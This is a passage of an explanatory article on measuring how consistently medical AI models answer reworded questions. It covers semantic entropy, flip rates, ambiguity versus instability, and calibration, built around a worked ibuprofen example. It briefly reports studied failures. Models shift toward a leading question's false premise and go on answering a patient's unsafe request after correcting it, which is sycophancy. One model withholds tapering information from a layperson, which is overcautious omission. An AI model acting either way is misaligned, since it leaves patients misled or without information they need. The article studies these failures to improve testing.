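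*Calibrated?* (2026) instead gives a language model all the answers, with written instructions to group those that share a core clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis, drug, drug class or plan, even if some are more detailed than others. This would work well for the ibuprofen question. But for a question about which blood thinner to prescribe, the model could group apixaban with rivaroxaban, which is in the same class but has a different dose. The researchers did not test the groupings extensively against experts' judgments.

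Some methods go back to text similarity because it is faster. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers whose embeddings are close, after attaching the question to each answer to give short replies some context. Instead of grouping answers, Carlini and colleagues measure the similarity of every pair, giving less weight to answers that don't address the question. Their similarity score is based on shared words, so it can rate "it is fine to take ibuprofen" and "it is not fine to take ibuprofen" as similar. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared an embedding method and an entailment method with a human's grouping of the same answers. The two methods matched the human's grouping about equally well, but neither matched it exactly.

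The grouping rule also affects the ibuprofen result. Suppose 5 of the 15 "avoid" answers actually said "ask your pharmacist first". If the tester groups these separately, the split becomes 10, 5 and 5, and the entropy rises from 0.81 to 1.5 bits although the answers are the same. A tester should therefore write the rule down before seeing any answers. Here, a sensible rule would be to group answers by whether a patient who followed them would take the tablet now.

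### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure is the agreement share, which is 15/20 = 0.75 in the example. It comes from self-consistency, in which a program samples several answers, keeps the most common one and can use its share as a confidence score. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to an identical question in this way. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) calculated the share across five rewordings of a fact. They didn't need to repeat each wording because they read the model's probabilities directly and took the most probable option.

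Semantic entropy uses the share of every group, not just the largest:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*. For the 20 ibuprofen answers this is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.811 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms, which would give 0.562 for the same answers, so a threshold from one paper may not work with another paper's formula.

Neither measure shows how much of the spread comes from the wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) divides total uncertainty into a part due to paraphrasing and a part due to random sampling. With entropy and an equal number of answers per wording, the division is

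$$H_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} H_w + H_{\text{wording}}$$

where $W$ is the number of wordings and $H_w$ is the entropy of the answers to wording *w*. Wordings 1 and 2 have an entropy of 0. Wordings 3, 4 and 5 each have an entropy of 0.811, because a 3–1 split gives the same value whichever answer is in the majority. The average is 3 × 0.811 / 5 = 0.487 bits. Subtracting this from the total leaves 0.325 bits, or 40% of the spread, for the wording.

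The leading question has a large effect on these figures:

| | All five wordings | Without wording 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | 15/20 = 0.75 | 14/16 = 0.875 |
| Total entropy | 0.811 | 0.544 |
| Average entropy within a wording | 0.487 | 0.406 |
| Entropy due to wording | 0.325 | 0.138 |
| Disagreement between two answers to the same wording | 9 of 30 pairs (30%) | 6 of 24 pairs (25%) |
| Disagreement between answers to different wordings | 66 of 160 pairs (41%) | 22 of 96 pairs (23%) |

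The 0.138 bits in the right-hand column is the smallest value possible when 2 of 16 answers are "fine", because four answers per wording can't reproduce the overall split exactly. It is therefore not evidence that the four neutral wordings also affect the answer. Comparing pairs of answers avoids this bias. Among the neutral wordings, answers to different wordings disagreed no more often than answers to the same wording.

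Even the effect of the leading question is uncertain with so few answers. If the five "fine" answers fell at random among the 20, the entropy due to wording would average 0.19 bits, and there would be a 16% chance that some wording got at least three of them. If the tester had singled out wording 4 in advance, the relevant figure would be the 3% chance that wording 4 got at least three. A sensible next step would be to ask wording 4 another 20 times.

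Repeating a single wording 20 times would take as many queries and could be badly misleading. Wording 1 might produce "avoid" every time, making the answer look stable. Wording 4, at the rate in the example, would produce about 5 answers of "avoid" and 15 of "fine". The entropy would again be 0.811 bits, but the most common answer would now be the dangerous one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also reports that, on survey questions, models trained to follow instructions tended to give a single answer repeatedly, even at different temperatures. An answer that stays the same across 20 repeats may therefore still change with the wording.

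Running the same check on a whole set of questions gives a flip rate, the share of rewordings that change the answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* tested 16 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found average flip rates of 7% to 17%, depending on the model and question set. On 15% to 37% of questions, some wordings got a right answer and others a wrong one. The researchers compressed the models to save memory, which sometimes affected the flip rate. On one question set, Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 3% at full precision and 7% when compressed. A hospital should therefore test the exact version it plans to use.

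### What the check costs

The ibuprofen check takes 22 calls to a language model: one to write the four rewordings, 20 to answer the question and one to group the answers. An ordinary reply takes one call. Testing the rewordings with three entailment models in both directions adds 24 runs, but these models are small and fast.

The delay grows much less than the number of calls because the model can generate the 20 answers at the same time. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.56 seconds for a single answer and 4.50 seconds for 20 answers plus a summary of them. Generating the 20 answers one after another would have taken about 31 seconds. With models that reason before they answer, the times were 3.60 seconds for one answer and 8.57 seconds for 20 answers and a summary. A system that also writes and checks rewordings needs extra time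 to do so before it can start on the answers. That hardly matters to a developer testing a model before release, but a live service would have to make 22 calls every time it ran the check.

### Cheaper signals

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* gives little support for using shifts in a model's confidence to predict when its answer will flip, which would let a system send fewer rewordings. Confidence here means the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option, not a figure that it wrote in its answer. Rewording shifted this probability by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points. On one question set, the size of a model's average shift had almost no relationship to how often its answers flipped, and on the other the relationship was modest. Two general-purpose models with 3 billion parameters both had an average shift of 5 points, but one flipped on 8% of rewordings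 and the other on 13%. These are averages for whole models, so they don't settle whether a shift on a particular question predicts that its answer will flip.

A developer can also estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a simple classifier, or probe, trained to predict from these activations whether the semantic entropy of the answers would be high or low. The probe could do this from the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so it adds almost no computation per question.

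Probes need access to a model's activations, which commercial services usually don't provide. This kind of probe is also trained on repeated answers to one wording, so even a perfect one would correctly predict a low spread for wording 1 of the ibuprofen question, and a user who typed wording 1 would learn nothing about wording 4. A developer could train a probe on the spread across rewordings instead, but would first have to run the full check on many training questions. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) has a similar design. The researchers ran each prompt ten times to measure how often an answer recurred, then deleted one part of the prompt at a time to see how much the answer depended on that part. Deleting part of a prompt can remove facts, so this doesn't test rewording, but the same approach would work with paraphrases.

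Asking the model how much its answers vary is the option that takes the least compute. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models predict their own behaviour poorly. In a test closer to the present question, Kirchhof and colleagues asked 16 models to summarise, in one reply, all the answers they might give and how likely each one was. A good summary would read something like "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille". To score a summary, the researchers hid words in the model's other answers and had a second model guess them, once using the summary and once using 50 real answers. A summary scored better when the two sets of guesses were closer.

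Summaries that the models wrote in one pass were generally no better than an ordinary answer, and often worse. When the models generated 20 answers and then summarised them, 15 of the 16 did better than with an ordinary answer. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. One failure was listing several answers when the model's sampled answers all agreed, which Qwen2.5 72B did on 36% of the questions when it reasoned through the possibilities. The questions tested general knowledge, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the variation came from repeating the same question. Predicting how an unseen wording would change the answer is probably harder.

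A model can still describe disagreement convincingly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, models that kept repeating one answer could accurately describe how a population of survey respondents would answer. If a doctor asks such a model how much opinions vary on ibuprofen with apixaban, the reply may fairly describe what clinicians think, but it would not show what the model will answer next time.

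Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list three possible diagnoses in a single reply. These replies averaged 677 tokens, against 1,191 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one diagnosis. The lists contained more correct diagnoses (0.79 per list, against 0.62), but the first diagnosis was right less often (42% against 50%). A second version added a confidence to each diagnosis, such as 40% for tuberculosis and 30% for pneumonia. Those percentages estimate how likely each diagnosis is to be right, which can differ from how often the model would give it.

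In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models so that the models' descriptions of their own behaviour match what they do across many related inputs. For the ibuprofen question, that would mean asking the model whether its advice would stay the same if the question were reworded, then comparing its prediction with the 20 answers.

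## Telling a justified change of answer from an unjustified one

Two versions of a question can require different answers. If the 67-year-old with the painful knee leaves out the apixaban and asks only "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", a different answer may be right, because the model doesn't have that information. A tester who finds that an answer has changed therefore needs to check whether the difference between the versions justifies the change.

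### Missing facts and double readings

Adding or dropping a fact justifies a change only if the fact could affect the conclusion. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, made this precise with clinical scoring systems such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. The known facts settle the classification when

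$$S_{\min} \geq \theta \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\max} < \theta$$

where $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest totals the patient could still have and $\theta$ is the threshold, here 2.

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, which is enough to be high-risk with or without diabetes. If one version of the question mentions diabetes and another leaves it out, changing the answer would be a mistake. Someone with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score anything from 1 to 4. A new version that adds "aged 80" can rightly change the answer, because the patient is then high-risk with or without a past stroke.

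Models are not reliable at this judgement. Watanabe and colleagues showed five models pairs of incomplete cases and asked which one contained enough information. Claude Opus 4.5, at the highest reasoning setting they tested, chose wrongly 12.5% of the time. When the researchers added one relevant fact to the insufficient case, without making it sufficient, its error rate rose to 23.3%. GPT-5.5's error rate at maximum reasoning rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, which could be chance. A more detailed version of a question may therefore get a firmer answer than its facts support.

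*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes missing facts from ambiguity, where the facts may all be there but the user could mean more than one thing. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, give the example "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", which an epidemiologist might put to a database of health records. "Over 18" could refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis, so two rewordings that settle this differently should get different numbers. A careful reader can spot both meanings in the original question, but missing facts are harder to notice. "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" is clear, yet nothing in it suggests that the user might be taking apixaban.

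### False presuppositions

Some questions rest on a false assumption. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum in which a clinician had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering as asked. In an example they wrote in the style of these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. The toe is red, and she thinks it has a splinter in it and asks how best to remove it. She assumes that she can treat this at home, but an injured, red toe in someone with diabetes needs urgent assessment in person. If she had asked "Should a doctor look at this?", "yes" would have been enough. The reply to the splinter question has to correct her assumption first, so the two replies should differ, but both should send her to a doctor.

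Models often correct the assumption and then answer the question anyway. GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption in 88 of 100 test questions, but in 73 of the 100 it gave the patient what they had asked for, such as instructions for removing the splinter. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 60. When the researchers gave the models a list of the false assumptions, GPT-5 still did so in 60 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33. A tester who compares only the opening lines of two replies could miss that a model went on to answer the question.

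Telling a model to look for false presuppositions also makes it reject true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash check presuppositions from questions about cancer. Working from its own knowledge, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. In a sample of 100 real chatbot questions on all subjects, about 13% contained a false presupposition. If every question contained exactly one presupposition and these rates held, the model would rightly object to 12 questions in 100 and wrongly object to nearly 60. Patients' questions may well contain more false presuppositions than general chat does, in which case a larger share of the objections would be right. *MedRedFlag* can't measure this error, since it contains only questions that needed correcting. Sambara and colleagues also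 warn that doubting what patients report can undermine their trust. A system should therefore have good evidence that a premise is false before changing its answer on that basis.

### Who is asking

Wording also gives clues about the user. A cardiologist who asks about apixaban and ibuprofen may want trial data, while a patient may want to know what to take tonight. The answers can justifiably differ in tone, vocabulary and detail, but they should reach the same clinical conclusion because the two drugs interact in the same way whoever is asking.

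In practice, the content changes as well. *IatroBench* (2026) includes a question about tapering off a drug, worded once as a layperson would ask it and once as a psychiatrist would. Claude Opus gave the psychiatrist a tapering schedule but withheld it from the layperson. DeepSeek calculated an equivalent dose of diazepam for the psychiatrist and sent the layperson to urgent care. Claude Opus scored 1.58 with the layperson's framing and 0.48 with the physician's on a scale where higher scores mean more harm from omitted information. Stopping some drugs without supervision is dangerous, which is a reason to refer the layperson to a doctor, but leaving out the schedule altogether is much more than a change of tone.

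Claiming expertise can also reduce how much information a user gets. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, which covers six models' advice on quitting smoking, self-described experts received fewer key facts than novices, perhaps because the models left out basics that an expert would find obvious. Five models showed this gap, and an instruction to include a minimum of facts narrowed it in three of them. The invented experts also differed from the novices in their jobs and smoking histories, so expertise may not be the whole cause.

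The hardest case is wording that is only weak evidence about the patient's health. Someone who writes "womb cancer" is probably not copying from a pathology report, and may have left out details that a doctor would include. The argument for using this evidence is that doctors do the same when they notice how a patient talks. The argument against is that word choice also reflects education and first language, so a model that acted on it would treat the same illness differently depending on who described it.

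A made-up example suggests that such evidence is usually weak. Suppose that 10% of people who ask about ibuprofen have kidney disease that they don't mention, and that they are 1.2 times as likely as everyone else to use everyday language. Seeing everyday language then raises the probability of kidney disease from 10% to 11.8%, which could change the advice only if the decision was already very close. Asking about kidney disease would give far better evidence than the patient's vocabulary. This favours basing the conclusion on the stated facts and treating lay wording as a reason to ask for more of them.

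A change of answer is easier to defend if clinicians make it too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* allows models' answers to be compared with clinicians' for messages that a model had rewritten to make the patient "sound more unsure" or "more expressive". However, tone and fact can be difficult to separate. For example, "I think the pain started yesterday" is weaker evidence about when the pain started than "The pain started yesterday".

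### Separating ambiguity from instability

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, who work at the drug company Bayer, developed a way to do part of this sorting automatically. They study systems that turn an epidemiologist's question into a database query, run the query and put the result into words. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model writes several readings of the question, each spelling out one thing the user could mean.
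2. The system answers each reading several times. In the tests on clinical data it answered three readings three times each.
3. Another model scores the similarity of every pair of readings and every pair of answers from 0 to 1. It scores two readings as alike if they would lead to equivalent queries.
4. The program calculates how widely the readings spread. This is the ambiguity score.
5. It calculates how much spread remains among the answers after accounting for the readings. This is the instability score.

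The idea is that if answers differ only because the question has two readings, they should agree once the system fixes the reading. If they still differ, ambiguity can't explain it. In the following invented case, a system writes two readings of each question and answers each reading four times:

| | Question with two real readings | Question with only one real reading |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" | "How many patients were over 18 when first diagnosed with atopic dermatitis?" |
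| Answers to the first reading | 5,200 four times | 3,100 twice, 5,200 twice |
| Answers to the second reading | 3,100 four times | 3,100 twice, 5,200 twice |
| Entropy of all eight answers | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the readings | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Average entropy within a reading | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A tester who looked only at the eight answers would see the same even split for both questions. But the user needs to clarify the first question, while the second is already clear. The system wrote two readings of the second question that mean the same thing, so that split is the system's fault.

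In this example each pair of readings either matches or doesn't. Real readings can be partly similar, and then a simple subtraction of entropies breaks down. On the clinical test it produced a negative instability score, which is meaningless, in 60% of cases. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi instead use a matrix operation called the Schur complement. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, it is

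$$S = W_{RR} - W_{RI}\,W_{II}^{-1}\,W_{IR}$$

where $W_{RR}$ holds the similarities between answers, $W_{II}$ holds the similarities between readings, and $W_{IR}$ and $W_{RI}$ record which reading produced which answer. The subtracted term is the part of the pattern among the answers that the readings account for. The instability score is an entropy calculated from what is left.

The researchers then ran the method as it would run in practice, with readings that the system generated itself. They put 109 questions to five models in four set-ups, giving 2,180 results, and split both scores at the median:

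| Ambiguity | Instability | Suggested response | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer | 8 of 542 | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Ask the user what they mean | 18 of 548 | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Have a person review the answer | 21 of 550 | 3.8% |
| High | High | Ask the user and review the answer | 48 of 540 | 8.9% |

The group that scored high on both scores contained 51% of the errors in 25% of the queries. A hospital that reviewed only this group would read 492 correct answers to find 48 wrong ones, and would miss another 47 wrong answers. The median split labels half of the queries "high" on each score, so a "high" ambiguity score means only that a query is more ambiguous than is typical for the set.

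The method's advantage is more in suggesting what to do than in finding errors. When the researchers fixed the readings in advance, the instability score ranked a wrong answer above a right one about 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a single score of overall spread. When the system wrote the readings itself, the figures were 65% and 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, mostly repeated the same errors every time, which no measure of spread can detect. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi did not test whether asking users or reviewing answers would have fixed the errors.

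All of these tests used database queries or general-knowledge questions. Clinical questions are probably harder to sort this way. A model can find two meanings of "over 18" in the question itself, but it won't recognize that the answer to "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" may depend on whether the patient takes apixaban unless it considers a patient who does.

### Asking a question back

When the answer depends on something only the user knows, rephrasing the question can't supply it. Abbasian and colleagues showed this with 1,034 simulated patients, each of whom initially mentioned only some of their symptoms. Five models named the exact diagnosis at most 11.0% of the time, whether they answered directly or rephrased the question first. The researchers then added a program that used a map of diseases and symptoms to choose up to five questions for the patient, and the models got 57.7% to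 71.1% right. The gain would probably be smaller with real patients, because the simulated ones always answered correctly and three respiratory illnesses made up two-thirds of the cases.

A system also has to recognise when to ask for clarification. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a probe to detect ambiguous questions from a model's activations before the model writes an answer. They had a language model make exam questions vaguer by removing details, using less specific terms or adding mild contradictions. If the probe's score for a question exceeded 0.5, the system asked. Across four open models and three question sets, accuracy rose by an average of 9.48 percentage points. The probe added little delay. Answers took about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, compared with 10 seconds or more for methods that sample several answers.

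This result is weak evidence of how well the system would work with patients. In the accuracy test, the researchers simulated users' clarifications by replacing each vague question with the original clear one, which is clearer than most patients could manage. They also measured accuracy only on vague questions, so a system that asked for clarification every time would have done at least about as well. The probe separated vague questions from clear ones almost perfectly in most tests, but it might have done so partly by recognising the style of the rewriting.

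Earlier results were worse. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gave models a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and let them ask a simulated patient for more. Simply prompting the models to ask questions lowered their accuracy by 11.3%, compared with answering straight away from the same limited information. Deciding when to ask was a large part of the problem. Accuracy improved by 22.3% when a model first reasoned about whether it had enough information, and the system repeated that judgement several times and combined the results, but it was still 10.3% below the accuracy of models given all the facts at the start. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old.

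Newer models still disagree about when to ask. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed three models 50 synthetic cases, each with a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of the cases, against 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports the opposite problem, that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them.

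Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked for useful facts, by comparing each fact it chose with one drawn at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after receiving the chosen fact and 57.1% after the random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. However, its diagnoses were correct 64.8% of the time with the chosen fact and 66.7% with the random one. Asking for a fact may therefore make a model more likely to answer without making its answers more accurate.

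Clarifying questions also help only if people answer them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, tested chatbots at Google with people who had health questions of their own. In one small study, only 1 of 10 participants directly answered the chatbot's questions, which were scattered through long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The researchers later put the questions in a separate column, next to the best answer so far. In a blinded comparison with 130 people, participants preferred this version to an ordinary chatbot for helpfulness and for tailoring to their situation, but had no clear preference on efficiency or on which they would use next time. The layout and the questions changed together, so either could explain the preference, and the study did not measure whether the answers were more accurate.

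### The leading question about ibuprofen

In the ibuprofen check, the wording "It's fine to take ibuprofen, right?" produced three of the five "fine" answers. It gives the same age, drug and symptom as the other wordings, so no new fact justifies the change. The question wrongly assumes that ibuprofen is fine, which is a reason to correct the user, but the model's answers shifted towards the false claim instead. The phrasing may show that the user is hoping for reassurance, so a gentler tone would be reasonable, but "fine" is still the wrong conclusion.

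The other two "fine" answers, to "is ibuprofen an option" and "Ibuprofen OK?", are less clear-cut because neither question specifies tablets. Ibuprofen also comes as a gel, which puts much less of the drug into the blood, so "fine" might be defensible if the model was describing the gel. A tester should read those answers in full before counting them as instability, even though the model gave different answers to identical wording. This defense doesn't apply to the leading question, which asks about *taking* ibuprofen.

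The "right?" could also be a sign that a doctor has already approved the ibuprofen. This is weak evidence, and the system can check it by asking. It doesn't need to wait for the reply before advising the patient to avoid the tablets, because the facts in the question already justify that advice.

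## What agreement shows about whether an answer is right

In the ibuprofen check, 15 of the 20 answers were "avoid", an agreement share of 0.75. That number helps a system decide whether to trust "avoid" only if wrong answers tend to have lower agreement than right ones. This is true of ordinary medical exam questions, with many exceptions. On the hardest questions, wrong answers can have as much agreement as right ones.

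### Measuring how well a score predicts errors

Researchers usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a worse score than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly has an AUROC of 1. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score better than right ones.

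Suppose three right answers have agreement shares of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have shares of 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher share in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but it is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90% confidence is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score.

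### Does a flip mean that the answer is wrong?

If a yes-or-no question has only one reading and a rewording flips the answer, one of the two answers must be wrong, but the flip doesn't show which. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, put 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to MedGemma 4B, with about five rewordings of each. Google's original model flipped on 74% of the questions but was right on 78.7% of them. Even if it flipped on every question it got wrong (21.3% of the total), it must also have flipped on questions it got right, and these made up at least 52.7% of the total. So the model had correctly answered at least 71% of the questions it flipped on.

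The same researchers had measured a flip rate of about 13% on larger sets, so the 74% is not the model's usual rate. About a fifth of the rewordings also reversed the question or changed its meaning, for instance to "Can you rule out X?", so a different answer to those can be correct.

Flips and errors tend to occur on the same questions. Further training raised the model's accuracy to 91.4% and cut its flip rate to 13%. The entropy of the further-trained model's yes and no probabilities, calculated from a single run, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.862 and flips with an AUROC of 0.823. When the model skipped the 20% of questions with the highest entropy, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and its flip rate roughly halved. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, a small change in wording can change the answer, and the model is also more likely to be wrong. For this kind of question,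 one run therefore gives a useful hint about how the model would respond to other wordings.

But a high AUROC doesn't make a model useful. Before further training, a second X-ray model in the same tests answered "yes" 89.6% of the time. It rarely flipped, and entropy predicted the few flips with an AUROC of 0.95.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is costs almost nothing, but older models gave nearly the same reply to every question. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, put 2,522 US licensing exam questions from the MedQA set to nine models. Each model chose a letter and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The typical rating was between 90 and 100 for every model. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model had assigned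 to the letter it chose, and this predicted errors better in all nine:

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right when token probability is above the cut-off | Right when it is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

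The researchers chose each cut-off on the same questions they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. GPT-4o's cut-off was a token probability that rounds to 100%, so any answer whose probability rounded to less than that fell in the lower group. Based on the published rates, that group held about 28% of GPT-4o's answers, and two-thirds of those were right. A low token probability is therefore a reason to check an answer, but most of the answers it flags may be correct.

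The method suits a model that immediately replies with a single letter. When a model writes an explanation first, the probability of the whole text mostly reflects how predictable its phrasing is. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found that the average probability of text from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had an AUROC of only 0.40 on MedQA. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that, within one model, a higher probability for the answer itself predicted correct answers when reasoning was off but errors when it was on.

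Stated confidence has become more useful in some newer models. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then asked each model to rate its answer. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

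$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group *m* and $n$ is the total. Zero is perfect, and 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
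| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by specialty. The models' average calibration error was 0.041 for questions on skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a model could be well calibrated across medicine as a whole but poorly calibrated in one specialty. Some of this error is due to chance. With 100 questions per specialty and 90% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of at least 0.02.

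### Agreement compared with the other signals

Stated confidence can also beat agreement. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 subjects. They averaged the confidence ratings attached to the most common answer, measured the agreement share, and tried the plain average of the two. On 818 health questions, the AUROCs were:

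| Answers per question | Stated confidence | Agreement share | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.699 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.634 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.738 | 0.695 | 0.774 |
| 8 | 0.743 | 0.718 | 0.779 |

Agreement between two answers is a much weaker sign of correctness than the ratings, partly because they can only match or differ, which leaves many ties. The gap shrinks from 8.5 points with two answers to 2.5 with eight. Combining agreement and ratings from two answers works better than using either alone with eight, and a system that already repeats a question can collect the ratings with almost no extra work.

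In other models, agreement separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. With Qwen3-8B on MedQA, Wang and colleagues measured 0.677 for agreement among eight answers and 0.585 for stated confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tests a model that runs on Apple devices, using questions on general knowledge and arithmetic. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, and agreement among five answers separated right from wrong much better.

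Stated confidence predicts correctness much better in some large 2026 models than in others. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, asked five of them 200 MedQA questions each and found AUROCs ranging from 0.461 for Kimi-K2.6 to 0.869 for Qwen3.7-Plus. These figures are rough because the models made so few mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 0.542, got only eight questions wrong. Still, a developer can't assume that stated confidence will be a useful signal in one model because it is in another.

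Semantic entropy adds little to the agreement share on multiple-choice questions, where each letter is already its own group and the measure is just the entropy of the votes. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.681, compared with 0.677 for the agreement share. Grouping by meaning matters when the answers are free text, because entropy calculated from word probabilities also counts differences in phrasing as uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted mistakes in free-text answers much better than this word-based measure.

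Harder questions weaken all of these signals. She and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B on MedQA and on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with ten options each. The gap in probability between the model's top two options predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.781 on MedQA and 0.506 on MedXpertQA. Agreement among five answers had an AUROC of 0.522 on 200 of the specialist questions, too few to distinguish it from chance. The model got only 14.8% of the specialist questions right, so this is an extreme case. But Qwen3.7-Plus got 57.5% right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.614, down from 0.869. A warning signal that works on exam questions could therefore fail on the cases where a specialist would want one.

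### Answers that are consistently wrong

Agreement can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. Wang and colleagues counted how often this happens, using a published system that draws eight answers from Qwen3-8B and stops if they all match. If they differ, it searches medical texts, adds what it finds to the question and asks again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, all eight answers matched in the first round for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On two other exam sets, 17.7% and 22.3% of the unanimous first-round answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, 29% of the questions got a unanimous answer in the first round, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong.

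The timing of agreement also matters. Verdicts that became unanimous only in the fourth round were wrong 58.2% of the time. By then the system had shown the model its earlier answers and told it to reduce uncertainty, so the instructions produced some of the agreement. A hospital that saw only the final vote would see eight out of eight whether the verdict became unanimous early or late. The final agreement share had an AUROC of 0.512 for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, which is close to chance.

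The evidence above comes from repeating one wording, but Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, found the same problem across rewordings. Five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters answered 200 questions from each of three medical sets at temperature 0. Each question came in five styles: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, a bare version and one telling the model to act as a doctor. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on all three sets and the least accurate of the four trained to follow instructions. On MedQA, its average agreement share was 0.888 and its accuracy was 40.0%. Llama 3.2 had a share of 0.776 and an accuracy of 49.0%, though that difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

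Hariprasad's counts also show how little stability revealed about Gemma 2's individual answers:

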